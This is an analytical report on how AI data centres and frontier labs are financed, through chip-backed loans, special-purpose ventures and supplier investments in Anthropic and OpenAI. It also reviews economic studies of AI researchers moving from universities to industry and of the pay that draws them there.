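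Some loans are secured on the chips. CoreWeave, a neocloud, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips, but chips lose value quickly. Suppose a lender provides $800 million against chips that cost $1 billion, and the borrower repays $160 million of the loan each year. After two years, the borrower still owes $480 million. If the chips have lost 30% of their value each year, they are worth $490 million, just enough to cover the debt. If they have lost 40% a year, they are worth $360 million, and the lender is $120 million short.

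The lender's main protection is the contract with the lab that rents the chips. A fall in demand for AI could weaken the lab and lower the resale price of chips at the same time.

### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

A technology company can also have a data centre built without borrowing the money itself. Investors set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to own the site, raise money for it and lease it to the technology company. If the special-purpose company fails, its lenders can take the site, but they normally can't claim the technology company's assets.

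Meta made a deal of this kind in October 2025 for Hyperion, a very large data centre campus in Louisiana. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% of a joint venture and Meta kept 20%. The partners expected to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion from the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Much of the rest of the funding came from bond investors led by PIMCO.

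Meta manages the construction and will lease the whole campus once it is finished, for an initial four years with options to extend. The rent will help repay the bonds. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta may have to compensate the venture, up to a fixed limit.

The four-year lease gives Meta some freedom and helps keep the venture's debt off its balance sheet, but the guarantee returns part of the risk to Meta. Without the guarantee, bond investors would have little reason to make a long loan against such a short lease, because few other companies could use a campus of that size.

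Fitzgerald adds a similar project in Texas and puts the expected cost of the two sites at $41 billion. Meta has agreed to invest 20%, or $8.2 billion, and expects to start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Other investors are responsible for the remaining $32.8 billion, nearly as much as Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who uses capital expenditure to estimate how much compute Meta will control could therefore miss two of its largest sites.

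### Suppliers that finance Anthropic

Supplier finance means a supplier lending money to a customer or buying its shares. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and the contracts filed with it contain the most detailed public account of this kind of finance at a frontier lab.

| Supplier | Finance under the 2026 agreements | Further finance originally available | Main condition | Ownership cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
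| Google | $10 billion of shares | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 | Revenue targets and terms in other compute contracts | 14.99% |
| Amazon | $5 billion of shares | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Compute-capacity milestones | 12% |
| Broadcom | None before the public offering | Up to $42 billion of notes | Only for rent on Broadcom's chips | None disclosed |

Google's agreement dates from March 2026 and Amazon's from April. Google can delay some of the money if Anthropic misses a revenue target, though Anthropic says it has always exceeded targets like these. Zinner reports that the $20 billion would shrink by up to $10 billion if Google used an option to buy shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. According to capefearadvisors, Google used the option in full, buying another $10 billion of shares, so it probably has only about $10 billion of further finance left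 to provide.

Amazon's conditions tie finance to its cloud business more directly than Google's do. Each $5 billion instalment becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. The amount of capacity and Google's revenue targets are both withheld from the published contracts.

The ownership caps limit the two suppliers' shareholdings, but each supplier can waive its own cap. Money that would take a supplier above its cap remains an interest-free loan. Amazon already holds $6.2 billion of such loans from earlier investments. They convert into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each, and those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83.

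Amazon chose not to waive its 12% ownership cap, so most of these loans have not converted into shares. It still owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering, which seems to exceed the cap. The cap may count shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which would make Amazon's percentage smaller. If all the loans converted, Amazon would own 23.6%, so its financial interest in Anthropic is much larger than its current shareholding.

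When the loans fall due, Amazon can also choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts. Unlike most lenders, Amazon might therefore not have to wait for payment if Anthropic were struggling.

Broadcom is offering Anthropic supplier credit. It will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on Anthropic's $125.2 billion TPU lease, so Anthropic never receives the money as cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, rising to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it, so $1 billion of rent paid in notes would become a debt of $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

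The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the money. Anthropic warned that a serious default could make much of the remaining lease due at once and restrict its use of the notes, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. Anthropic could therefore lose access to this finance when it needed it most. It also told prospective shareholders that Broadcom's two roles create potential conflicts of interest.

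Other suppliers have bought shares with no published loan attached. Of the $26 billion that seven technology companies invested alongside Anthropic's public offering, NVIDIA provided $10 billion, the same amount as Google. AMD invested $2.5 billion, which counts towards the investment of up to $5 billion it promised in a July hardware supply agreement. Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron invested $1 billion each, and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC invested $500 million.

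### Amazon's and NVIDIA's promises to OpenAI

Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in February 2026, $35 billion depends on OpenAI's postponed public offering or a technological milestone.

NVIDIA signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. That plan never became a binding contract. NVIDIA instead promised $30 billion in the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. In November, NVIDIA reported $20 billion of outstanding commitments to buy shares in other companies, according to capefearadvisors. That is less than the $30 billion it promised OpenAI, so NVIDIA has probably paid OpenAI at least $10 billion, unless the two have changed the terms.

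### How circular financing lowers a supplier's cost

Suppose a cloud provider invests an amount I in a lab, the lab spends a share s of it on the provider's cloud, and the provider keeps a margin m on those sales. The provider's profit on the sales is m × s × I, so:

- net outlay = I − msI = I(1 − ms)

If the provider invests $5 billion, with s = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the lab spends $4 billion on the provider's cloud. Serving the lab costs the provider $2 billion, which leaves a profit of $2 billion. The provider has then spent a net $3 billion on shares priced at $5 billion, and it can report $4 billion of extra revenue.

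A margin of 50% may be too high. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39%. At that margin, the net outlay would be about $3.5 billion, or more if the lab had negotiated a large discount.

The formula also assumes that the provider couldn't have sold the same capacity to anyone else. If another customer would have paid the same price, the investment brought in no extra profit and cost the full $5 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that the company still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). While chips are that scarce, circular financing probably creates few additional sales. It would matter more in a slump, when a supplier might fund a lab mainly to keep its machines busy.

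Supplier money also covers only part of what the labs have promised to spend. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before 2026. If Anthropic draws everything Amazon now offers, the total will reach $28 billion, about a quarter of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, its other investors or lenders.

### Lab valuations in suppliers' profits

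Owning shares in a lab can also change a supplier's reported profit. When a private company sells new shares at a higher price, accounting rules generally require investors to revalue similar shares they already hold, and the increase counts as profit even though they haven't sold anything.

Anthropic was valued at $380 billion after its February 2026 funding round and at $900 billion in May, just before it received new investment. The stake of an investor that owned 10% throughout would have risen from $38 billion to $90 billion, and the investor could have reported a $52 billion gain without receiving any cash.

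Alphabet's actual gain was larger. It made $99.0 billion in the second quarter on holdings that included Anthropic and SpaceX, then lost $8.7 billion on such investments in the third, according to *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. As a result, its third-quarter net income was lower than a year earlier, although its operating profit, which excludes these gains and losses, rose by 30%.

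Amazon's second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mostly on Anthropic, 陆 reports. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's net income was slightly lower than a year earlier, even though operating profit rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, because the 2025 figure included a $9.5 billion gain of the same kind.

Not every stake affects profit in this way. Amazon records changes in the value of its convertible loans to Anthropic outside net income, while Anthropic records any increase in their value as a cost, so a rising share price can make Anthropic look less profitable. Microsoft's results have included a share of OpenAI's losses. Its net income rose by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or by 18% excluding the effect of its OpenAI investment, according to figures in 智通财经's *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%* (2026).

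Anthropic's stock market listing lets its investors value their shares at a public price. Google owns about 1.77 billion shares, so each $10 change in the price changes the value of its holding by about $17.7 billion, more than Google Cloud's operating profit for a quarter. Operating profit and free cash flow are better guides than these changes in value to whether selling AI is profitable.

### The argument over a bubble

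People who fear a bubble point out that much of the spending depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co described "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. If either lab failed, a supplier could lose a customer, an investment and a borrower at once.

The businesses that pay for the spending are also under some pressure. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it published the results, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. Meta's AI service, Muse, is so expensive to run that Meta is counting on a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency over the next year to help make it profitable.

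The companies answer that customers are already paying. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the capacity almost as quickly. Large American companies are spending nearly seven times as much on Amazon's Bedrock marketplace as they were a year ago.

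AWS has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, which is strong evidence that demand exists, but it is less clear how much of that demand would survive without the AI labs' own borrowing and fundraising. Amazon's known contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total about $248 billion, which would be 43% of the backlog if all of it counted. Current cloud profits also give too favourable a picture, because most of the depreciation on 2026's purchases is still to come.

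Lenders can lose money even when demand is real. In the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent lent young telecoms companies money to buy its products. Internet traffic kept growing, but many of those customers had borrowed too much and went bankrupt, so Lucent lost much of what it had lent them.

Central banks worry mainly that a fall in share prices could spread to lenders. The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that losses on this lending could add to the damage from a fall in share prices. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. Both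 warnings came before most of the borrowing and supplier finance of 2026, so lenders probably have more at stake now.

The best evidence against a bubble would be labs paying their compute bills from sales to customers, without new money from suppliers. Anthropic's cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 is some evidence of this, although most of its long-term contracts have not yet started. Rental prices for older chips would also help show whether there is a bubble. If three-year-old accelerators still earn most of what they did when new, it is reasonable to assume a six-year life, and the loans secured on them are fairly safe. If rents fell sharply while AI use kept growing, that would mean the companies had built too much capacity or paid too much for it.

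A regulator would also need to know who would bear the losses. Alphabet could absorb a bad investment from its advertising profits, but a neocloud with loans secured on its chips might fail and pass the loss to its lenders. Listed companies publish their own debts, but private lenders and special-purpose companies publish much less, so the risk is hardest to measure in the part of the market that uses the most borrowed money.

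## How many researchers left universities, and what happened to research

The companies that borrow money to build data centres also spend heavily on staff, many of whom used to work or study at universities. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so economists have to reconstruct their careers from papers, payroll records and online profiles. Papers alone are a poor guide because researchers who join companies publish less and soon become hard to track that way.

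### A count from payroll records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which the Becker Friedman Institute summarised, contains the most detailed count so far. The team matched author names on academic papers to US Census Bureau records of employers and pay, which continue to follow people who stop publishing. They counted as an AI researcher anyone who had published more papers in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision or data science, than in any other field. This gave them 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. The true number is higher, because they could match only 63% of the author names.

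The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. But "industry" in this study means every employer outside higher education, including health care, where researchers over 45 who left universities often went. The share working for technology companies is therefore lower than 68%, and the share at frontier labs is much lower still.

Universities gained AI researchers too, though more slowly than industry did.

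| | Universities, early 2000s | Universities, about 2020 | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the study | 3,800 | 12,000 | 3,500 | 22,500 |
| Pay needed to be in the top 1% (2015 dollars) | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Median age | 42 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
| Share who are women | 16% | 29% | 19% | 23% |

About 2.2% of university AI researchers moved to industry in 2010, and 3.4% in 2021. Among the researchers in the study, that is roughly 180 people in 2010 and 400 in 2021.

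### Who left, and for what pay

Most of those who left were young. In 2021, 6.6% of university AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. Many industry researchers were immigrants. The US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell from 51% in the 2000s to 45% in the 2010s, while the shares born in China and India rose. The number born in the US still grew by about 4,300 because industry hired so many people.

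Akcigit and colleagues also found a shift towards large, established companies, which they defined as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. After 2017, the yearly share of young university researchers who joined such companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who joined other employers stayed at 2.6%. They note that the shift coincided with the publication of the transformer, which worked best with the data and computers that large companies had. But Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so part of the shift may come from Google changing category rather than from researchers changing their preferences. The overall increase in departures doesn't depend on this definition.

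Pay for top AI researchers grew much faster in industry than in universities. The gap between the pay needed to be in the top 1% of each sector widened from $294,000 in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021, a fivefold increase. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%. The AI figures include share options that employees had cashed in, but not options they still held or profits from selling shares, so the real gap was probably larger.

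Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation over the same period, mostly because the growing field took in more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn much less than professors. Average pay for US university teachers in all subjects fell by less than 1%.

### What researchers produced after they moved

People who change jobs differ from people who stay, and they often get a pay rise wherever they go. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared researchers who left for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. They followed both groups for several years before and after the move.

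Three years after moving to industry, the researchers were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison. They had 530% more patents and earned 63% more. Scientists in general gained 23% in earnings from such a move.

The percentage increase in patents is so high because the researchers had very few to begin with. Before moving, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, or one patent every 17 years. If their output would otherwise have stayed level, the estimates imply about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year after the move. That is about four fewer papers for each extra patent. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about twice the earlier rate to 18 times that rate. The estimate for papers is much more precise, with an interval of 57% to 71% fewer.

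The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move, which supports the comparison, but some researchers may have chosen industry because they already wanted to stop writing papers. The estimates exclude anyone who returned to a university within four years. About 30% of those who left were no longer in industry five years later, and the effect on the careers of this 30% was probably smaller.

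### What a conference paper is worth to a technology company

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied the beginning of researchers' careers. They used online professional profiles to trace the job histories of about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. They focused particularly on six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

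Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked at one of the six companies three years later, and 26% had a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Of those who finished in 2020, 11% worked at one of the companies three years later and 15% had a tenure-track job. The shift from universities to companies was slightly larger among graduates of the 50 best computer science departments than among the rest, so the companies weren't just taking people universities didn't want.

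Researchers with more AI papers were also more likely to join the six companies. Companies may look for people who publish, or people who want to work for these companies may choose to write about AI. To test whether publication itself makes a difference, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases both rejected and accepted papers, along with the referees' scores.

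Referees score each ICLR paper from 1 to 10, and 6 means it is just good enough to accept. Decisions on papers with very high or low scores are fairly predictable, but decisions on those in the middle depend a lot on the editor. When NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested its review process in 2014, a second group of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Two researchers with similar papers can therefore get different results largely by luck.

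The study covered nearly 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020 and didn't already work for the six companies. Accepted authors had better scores and somewhat different backgrounds, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled them in scores, age, education and past jobs. They then compared how each group's employment changed:

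- effect of acceptance = change among accepted authors − change among similar rejected authors

After the conference, the share of authors working at one of the six companies rose by about 7.9 percentage points among those whose papers were accepted and 3.5 points among similar authors whose papers were rejected, so acceptance added about 4.4 points. The effect was about 3 points in the first year and between 4.5 and 6.7 in the next two. Miserocchi and colleagues summarise the effect as 2 to 6 points.

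Acceptance mattered most for students and recent PhDs in temporary research posts. It raised their chance of working at one of the six companies after three years by 9.4 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for established academics. Among the students and recent PhDs, the lasting increase in company jobs was almost entirely among men, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track job.

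This is good evidence that the companies recruit on the basis of academic publications. Universities and volunteer referees do much of the work of producing those publications. The groups weren't perfectly matched. Accepted papers had an average score of 6.5, compared with 6.2 for the weighted rejected papers, so slightly better research may explain part of the effect. The experiment also doesn't measure how many people universities lost, since many of these students might have gone to industry anyway.

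### The estimate of 1,000 missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues also estimated how much public research is lost when people join the six companies. They compared these researchers with others who took tenure-track jobs, from five years before each move to five years after. By the fifth year after the move, researchers at the companies were publishing 57% less than expected based on the comparison group. Measured the same way, their AI papers were down 46% and their other computer science papers were down 65%.

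To turn this into a total, they made a rough calculation:

- missing papers a year = number of researchers who moved × fall in papers per researcher

Output fell by 0.099 AI papers a year for each researcher, or 1,050 in total. The paper doesn't give the number of researchers used, but these two figures imply about 10,600. The same method gives a fall of 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. For comparison, NeurIPS alone accepted about 3,200 papers in 2023.

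The calculation assumes that everyone who joined the six companies would otherwise have published like a tenure-track academic. Universities probably didn't have 10,600 such jobs to offer, so many of these people would have gone to another company. The calculation also appears to count each author separately, although ICLR papers had about five authors on average. If two people who would have written a paper together both joined Google, it would count two missing papers instead of one. Some papers would also have appeared anyway, with one fewer author. The estimate of 1,000 papers for the six companies is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

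Miserocchi and colleagues also note that the estimate is uncertain because researchers who later joined the companies had been publishing more and more before they moved. The estimate is too high if they were trying to impress recruiters, since they would have slowed down anyway, and too low if they were on their way to becoming very productive. The total leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have hired many researchers since.

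### Where the "100 times" comparison comes from

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of papers and found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reported that in the study's model, which was based on nearly seven million papers, some researchers were 100 times more likely than others to move to industry in the following year.

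The ratio compares researchers who are about five years into their careers and among the most cited in the field with researchers who have worked for ten years and have an average number of citations. It therefore combines the effect of being at an earlier career stage with the effect of being highly cited. If each effect made a move ten times more likely, together they would make it 100 times more likely.

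A ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. If the average ten-year veteran had a 0.05% chance of moving in a given year, a young star who was 100 times as likely to move would still have only a 5% chance. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, researchers under 40 were six times as likely to leave as older ones. This figure is more useful for comparing generations because it covers everyone in each age group.

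Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that researchers' papers tended to become less original and less influential after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues, however, found that researchers who joined the six companies became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but about 50% more likely to publish an AI paper among the most cited tenth. These findings can both be true, since a large company may keep most of its researchers' work private while giving a few of them the computers and colleagues to write very influential papers. Smaller companies may offer less of that help.

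### Professors who left and the students they didn't teach

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) searched 4,086 online profiles of AI professors and found 211, about one in 20, who had fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. Google and DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon University lost the most, 16, all from permanent posts.

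The number of AI professors leaving universities each year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Those who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost at least one AI professor in a given year, those leaving accounted for about 5% of all citations to the university's AI professors between 2005 and 2011, but almost 19% in 2018.

Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI start-ups. When more tenured professors left a university, fewer of its students later founded AI companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures four to six years before students graduated was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in the number of founders. The start-ups these students founded also raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less each.

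The average university in the study produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% fall would mean one fewer founder about every 30 years. At Stanford, which produced 125 in nine years, it would mean roughly two fewer every three years. Most of the harm would therefore fall on a few universities. The effect was also stronger for departures from the ten highest-ranked computer science departments.

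Gofman and Jin think the main cause is that students learned less about AI. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because those students had already studied with the professor. Founders with a master's degree or PhD, who need more specialised teaching, were affected most. Start-ups in other kinds of information technology didn't suffer, so a general decline at these universities is an unlikely explanation.

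The study doesn't measure what students learned, so its evidence for this explanation is indirect. Companies that hired a university's professors may also have hired more of its graduates, leaving fewer to start businesses. Gofman and Jin think this is less likely because they would expect the effect to appear sooner. A fall in student start-ups also doesn't mean that start-ups fell overall, since the departing professors founded 62 companies and raised more money on average than student founders did.

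### Who produces the leading papers and models

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), now mainly of historical interest, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Miserocchi and colleagues later put that share at more than 45%.

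Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, while universities were still the largest source of highly cited papers. Akcigit and colleagues similarly found that industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over two decades, even as its share of researchers rose to 68%. Governments can still rely largely on universities for published research on AI, but they have to go to companies to examine the most capable models.

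Companies may also influence research at universities. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 studies with both a paper and computer code available. Most came from all-academic teams, which worked differently from company researchers. When academics worked with company researchers, their questions and methods were closer to those of industry, and their papers and code were more successful. This doesn't prove that companies changed the academics' interests, since the academics may have chosen partners who already shared them.

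Several earlier studies that Houssard reviews found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies took part. Some of this was to be expected, because neural networks became so successful that researchers had good reason to spend less time on the alternatives. The risk is that if progress with this approach stopped, fewer people would be ready with a different one, as Hinton and a few others once were with neural networks.

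Miserocchi and colleagues' data suggest that when researchers join large companies, their publications fall more sharply in some subjects than in others. In a group of subjects that includes security, privacy and how people use computers, publications fell by 87%, compared with 46% for AI. The researchers had written few papers on these subjects before joining, so the number lost was small. But regulators need this work because it helps people outside a company judge whether its products are safe.

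### Fewer independent critics

University researchers can test a company's claims without asking its permission. Akcigit and colleagues list peer review, replication and independent evaluation among universities' contributions. Schneier and Sanders worry that the loss of staff threatens this work.

A 2020 dispute at Google illustrates how a company can restrict what its researchers publish. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru objected and soon lost her job, although Google said she had resigned. The paper still came out in 2021, and its authors included two University of Washington researchers, over whom Google had no such control.

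The same concern applies to people who study AI's effects on society. In 2026, according to Jewish World Review, Alexander Imas joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic. All three are economists who had published research on the possible economic benefits of advanced AI, and all are on leave from their universities. They may learn things about AI's economic effects that no outsider could, but governments now have fewer experts to consult who have no stake in these companies.

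None of the four studies counted critical papers before and after a move, so the evidence for a loss of criticism is much weaker than the evidence for a fall in publications. Employees can also criticise a model in ways outsiders can't, because they can examine it before release and see how it was trained. But the public has to trust the company to act on what employees find, and often to disclose it.

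### Is "drain" the right word?

The number of AI researchers at universities more than tripled in Akcigit and colleagues' study, even though "brain drain" suggests that universities are running out of them. The count includes doctoral students on university payrolls, so it doesn't show that the number of professors tripled. Many of the people who "left" were also students taking a job after their degree. Universities have always trained more researchers than they could employ, and few people would consider such graduates a loss in other fields, such as when medical school graduates go to work in hospitals.

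Many moves are also partial or temporary. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's study, 70 kept their university posts. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, based on payroll records that miss much consulting work. Someone with two jobs can bring knowledge and data back to students, but may have less time for them and a reason not to criticise the second employer.

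Researchers can publish fewer papers and still produce as much knowledge, including public knowledge. Google researchers published the transformer for anyone to use, and Meta released the parameters of its Llama models. Patents also publicly explain how an invention works, although they restrict who can use it. Companies also have a financial reason to allow publication. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that researchers will accept about 20% less pay for a job that lets them publish. But a company has less reason to be open when its discoveries could help a rival, and frontier labs have become more secretive about training.

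The word "drain" best describes the loss of senior professors from leading departments. They are few, but they teach the next generation, and a university can't quickly replace someone with decades of experience. The word fits the departure of new PhDs less well, because universities continue to produce them in large numbers.

All of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Gofman and Jin's records of departures end in 2018 and the census data end in 2021, both before ChatGPT's release. Miserocchi and colleagues' job histories run to 2023, but the last graduates in their comparison finished in 2020. Since 2021, companies have offered some researchers far more than that year's $1.94 million threshold for the top 1%, so departures may well have increased, but no study of comparable quality has yet measured any increase.

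## How companies outbid universities for researchers

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, on top of their salaries, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Universities have no shares to offer, so they compete for researchers mainly with the freedom to choose problems and publish the results, students to work with, and tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons.

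A frontier lab also offers thousands of AI chips, colleagues who have already trained leading models, and some influence over products that hundreds of millions of people use. That influence can disappoint researchers, and one resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 out of fear that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control.

Tenure gives young researchers only a limited reason to stay at universities, because they don't have it yet. A new professor in the United States typically works for about six years before the university decides whether to grant it. Someone finishing a PhD is therefore comparing a company's offer with only a chance of a permanent post.

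### How much pay researchers give up for freedom

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the MIT economist Scott Stern measured how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish. He compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. Employers that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less on average, even when he left out university jobs. The result depends on comparing offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

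Companies also allow publishing because contact with outside science gives them early access to useful discoveries, and they may share the gains with their staff. If they do, the higher pay would hide part of the pay cut that scientists accept for the freedom to publish, so that freedom could be worth more than 25% of pay to them.

The discount that a researcher has to accept to work at a university is:

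- discount = 1 − university pay ÷ company pay

| | Company pay | University pay | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher who moved, 2001–2021 | $163 for every $100 at a university | $100 | 39% |
| Pay needed to be in the top 1%, 2021 (2015 dollars) | $1.94 million | $392,000 | 80% |
| Average OpenAI employee against a top-1% academic, 2025 | About $1.7 million | About $530,000 | 69% |

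The first two rows use the census study by Akcigit and colleagues. The third adds the average share award to a $200,000 salary, which Fore gives as the starting point for many OpenAI jobs, and adjusts the academic threshold for inflation. The gap in that row is very large even though it compares an average employee with one of the best-paid academics.

If a researcher would accept 25% less pay for a university's freedom, the university in the first row needs to raise pay by 22% to compete, and the one in the second row needs to pay 3.7 times as much. Universities therefore have a reasonable chance of keeping many ordinary AI researchers by raising pay, but very little chance of keeping the most sought-after ones that way.

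Stern studied biologists and mostly compared one employer with another, so 25% is only a rough guide to how much pay AI researchers would give up for a professorship. Some would clearly give up more. Even in 2021, fewer than 4% of university AI researchers moved to industry.

### What a company offer contains

A typical offer combines a salary, a yearly bonus, shares and sometimes a signing bonus. The employee usually earns the shares over four years, which is called vesting. Often, a quarter of the shares vest after the first year and the rest vest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares.

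Competition has made these terms more generous. OpenAI dropped a six-month wait before new employees' shares began to vest, according to Particle.news's *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. In August 2025 it also gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, CTech reports.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs occasionally arrange for employees to sell vested shares to approved investors. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. Some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. After a listing, employees usually have to wait some months before they can sell on the stock market.

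### How a rising valuation multiplies an old grant

Shares can turn a good offer into a fortune. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists at a well-funded start-up could get grants of $2 million to $4 million. Suppose Anthropic had granted a researcher $2 million of shares in March 2025, when investors valued it at $61.5 billion. By May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion, almost 16 times as high, but that total includes new investors' money. The change in the share price between two rounds is:

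- growth in share price = new pre-money valuation ÷ previous post-money valuation

For Anthropic's next three rounds, this gives 170 ÷ 61.5, 350 ÷ 183 and 900 ÷ 380, or about 2.8, 1.9 and 2.4. Their product is about 12.5, so the $2 million grant would have grown to about $25 million in 14 months. The real figure may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic also issued shares to its staff between rounds.

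Published pay figures mostly leave out this growth because accountants generally value a share award on the day a company grants it. A researcher who joined Anthropic in early 2025 may have earned many times the pay recorded in the company's accounts, while someone who joins just before the share price falls will earn less than the recorded amount.

### Documented pay in 2025 and 2026

News reports often treat average pay, reported offers and signed contracts as the same thing. The table contains no signed contracts because labs almost never publish individual researchers' contracts.

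| Who | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all staff, 2025 | $1.5 million each in shares | Average from documents shown to investors |
| OpenAI's UK company, 2025 | £2.3 million each | Average from filed accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $107,000 each per month | Average from the prospectus |
| Co-founder of an AI agent start-up, 2025 | $250 million over four years | Reported offer from Meta |
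| Andrew Tulloch, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion | Reported offer from Meta, which he declined |

The accounts of OpenAI's UK company are the most detailed of these sources. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the company had an average of 110 employees and spent £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on share awards. Some of them work in sales, marketing and government relations. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), summarising the Guardian, adds that pay varies widely and is highest for researchers, so a typical employee probably earns much less than the average and a leading researcher much more. The company also received £4.7 million from British taxpayers through a research tax credit.

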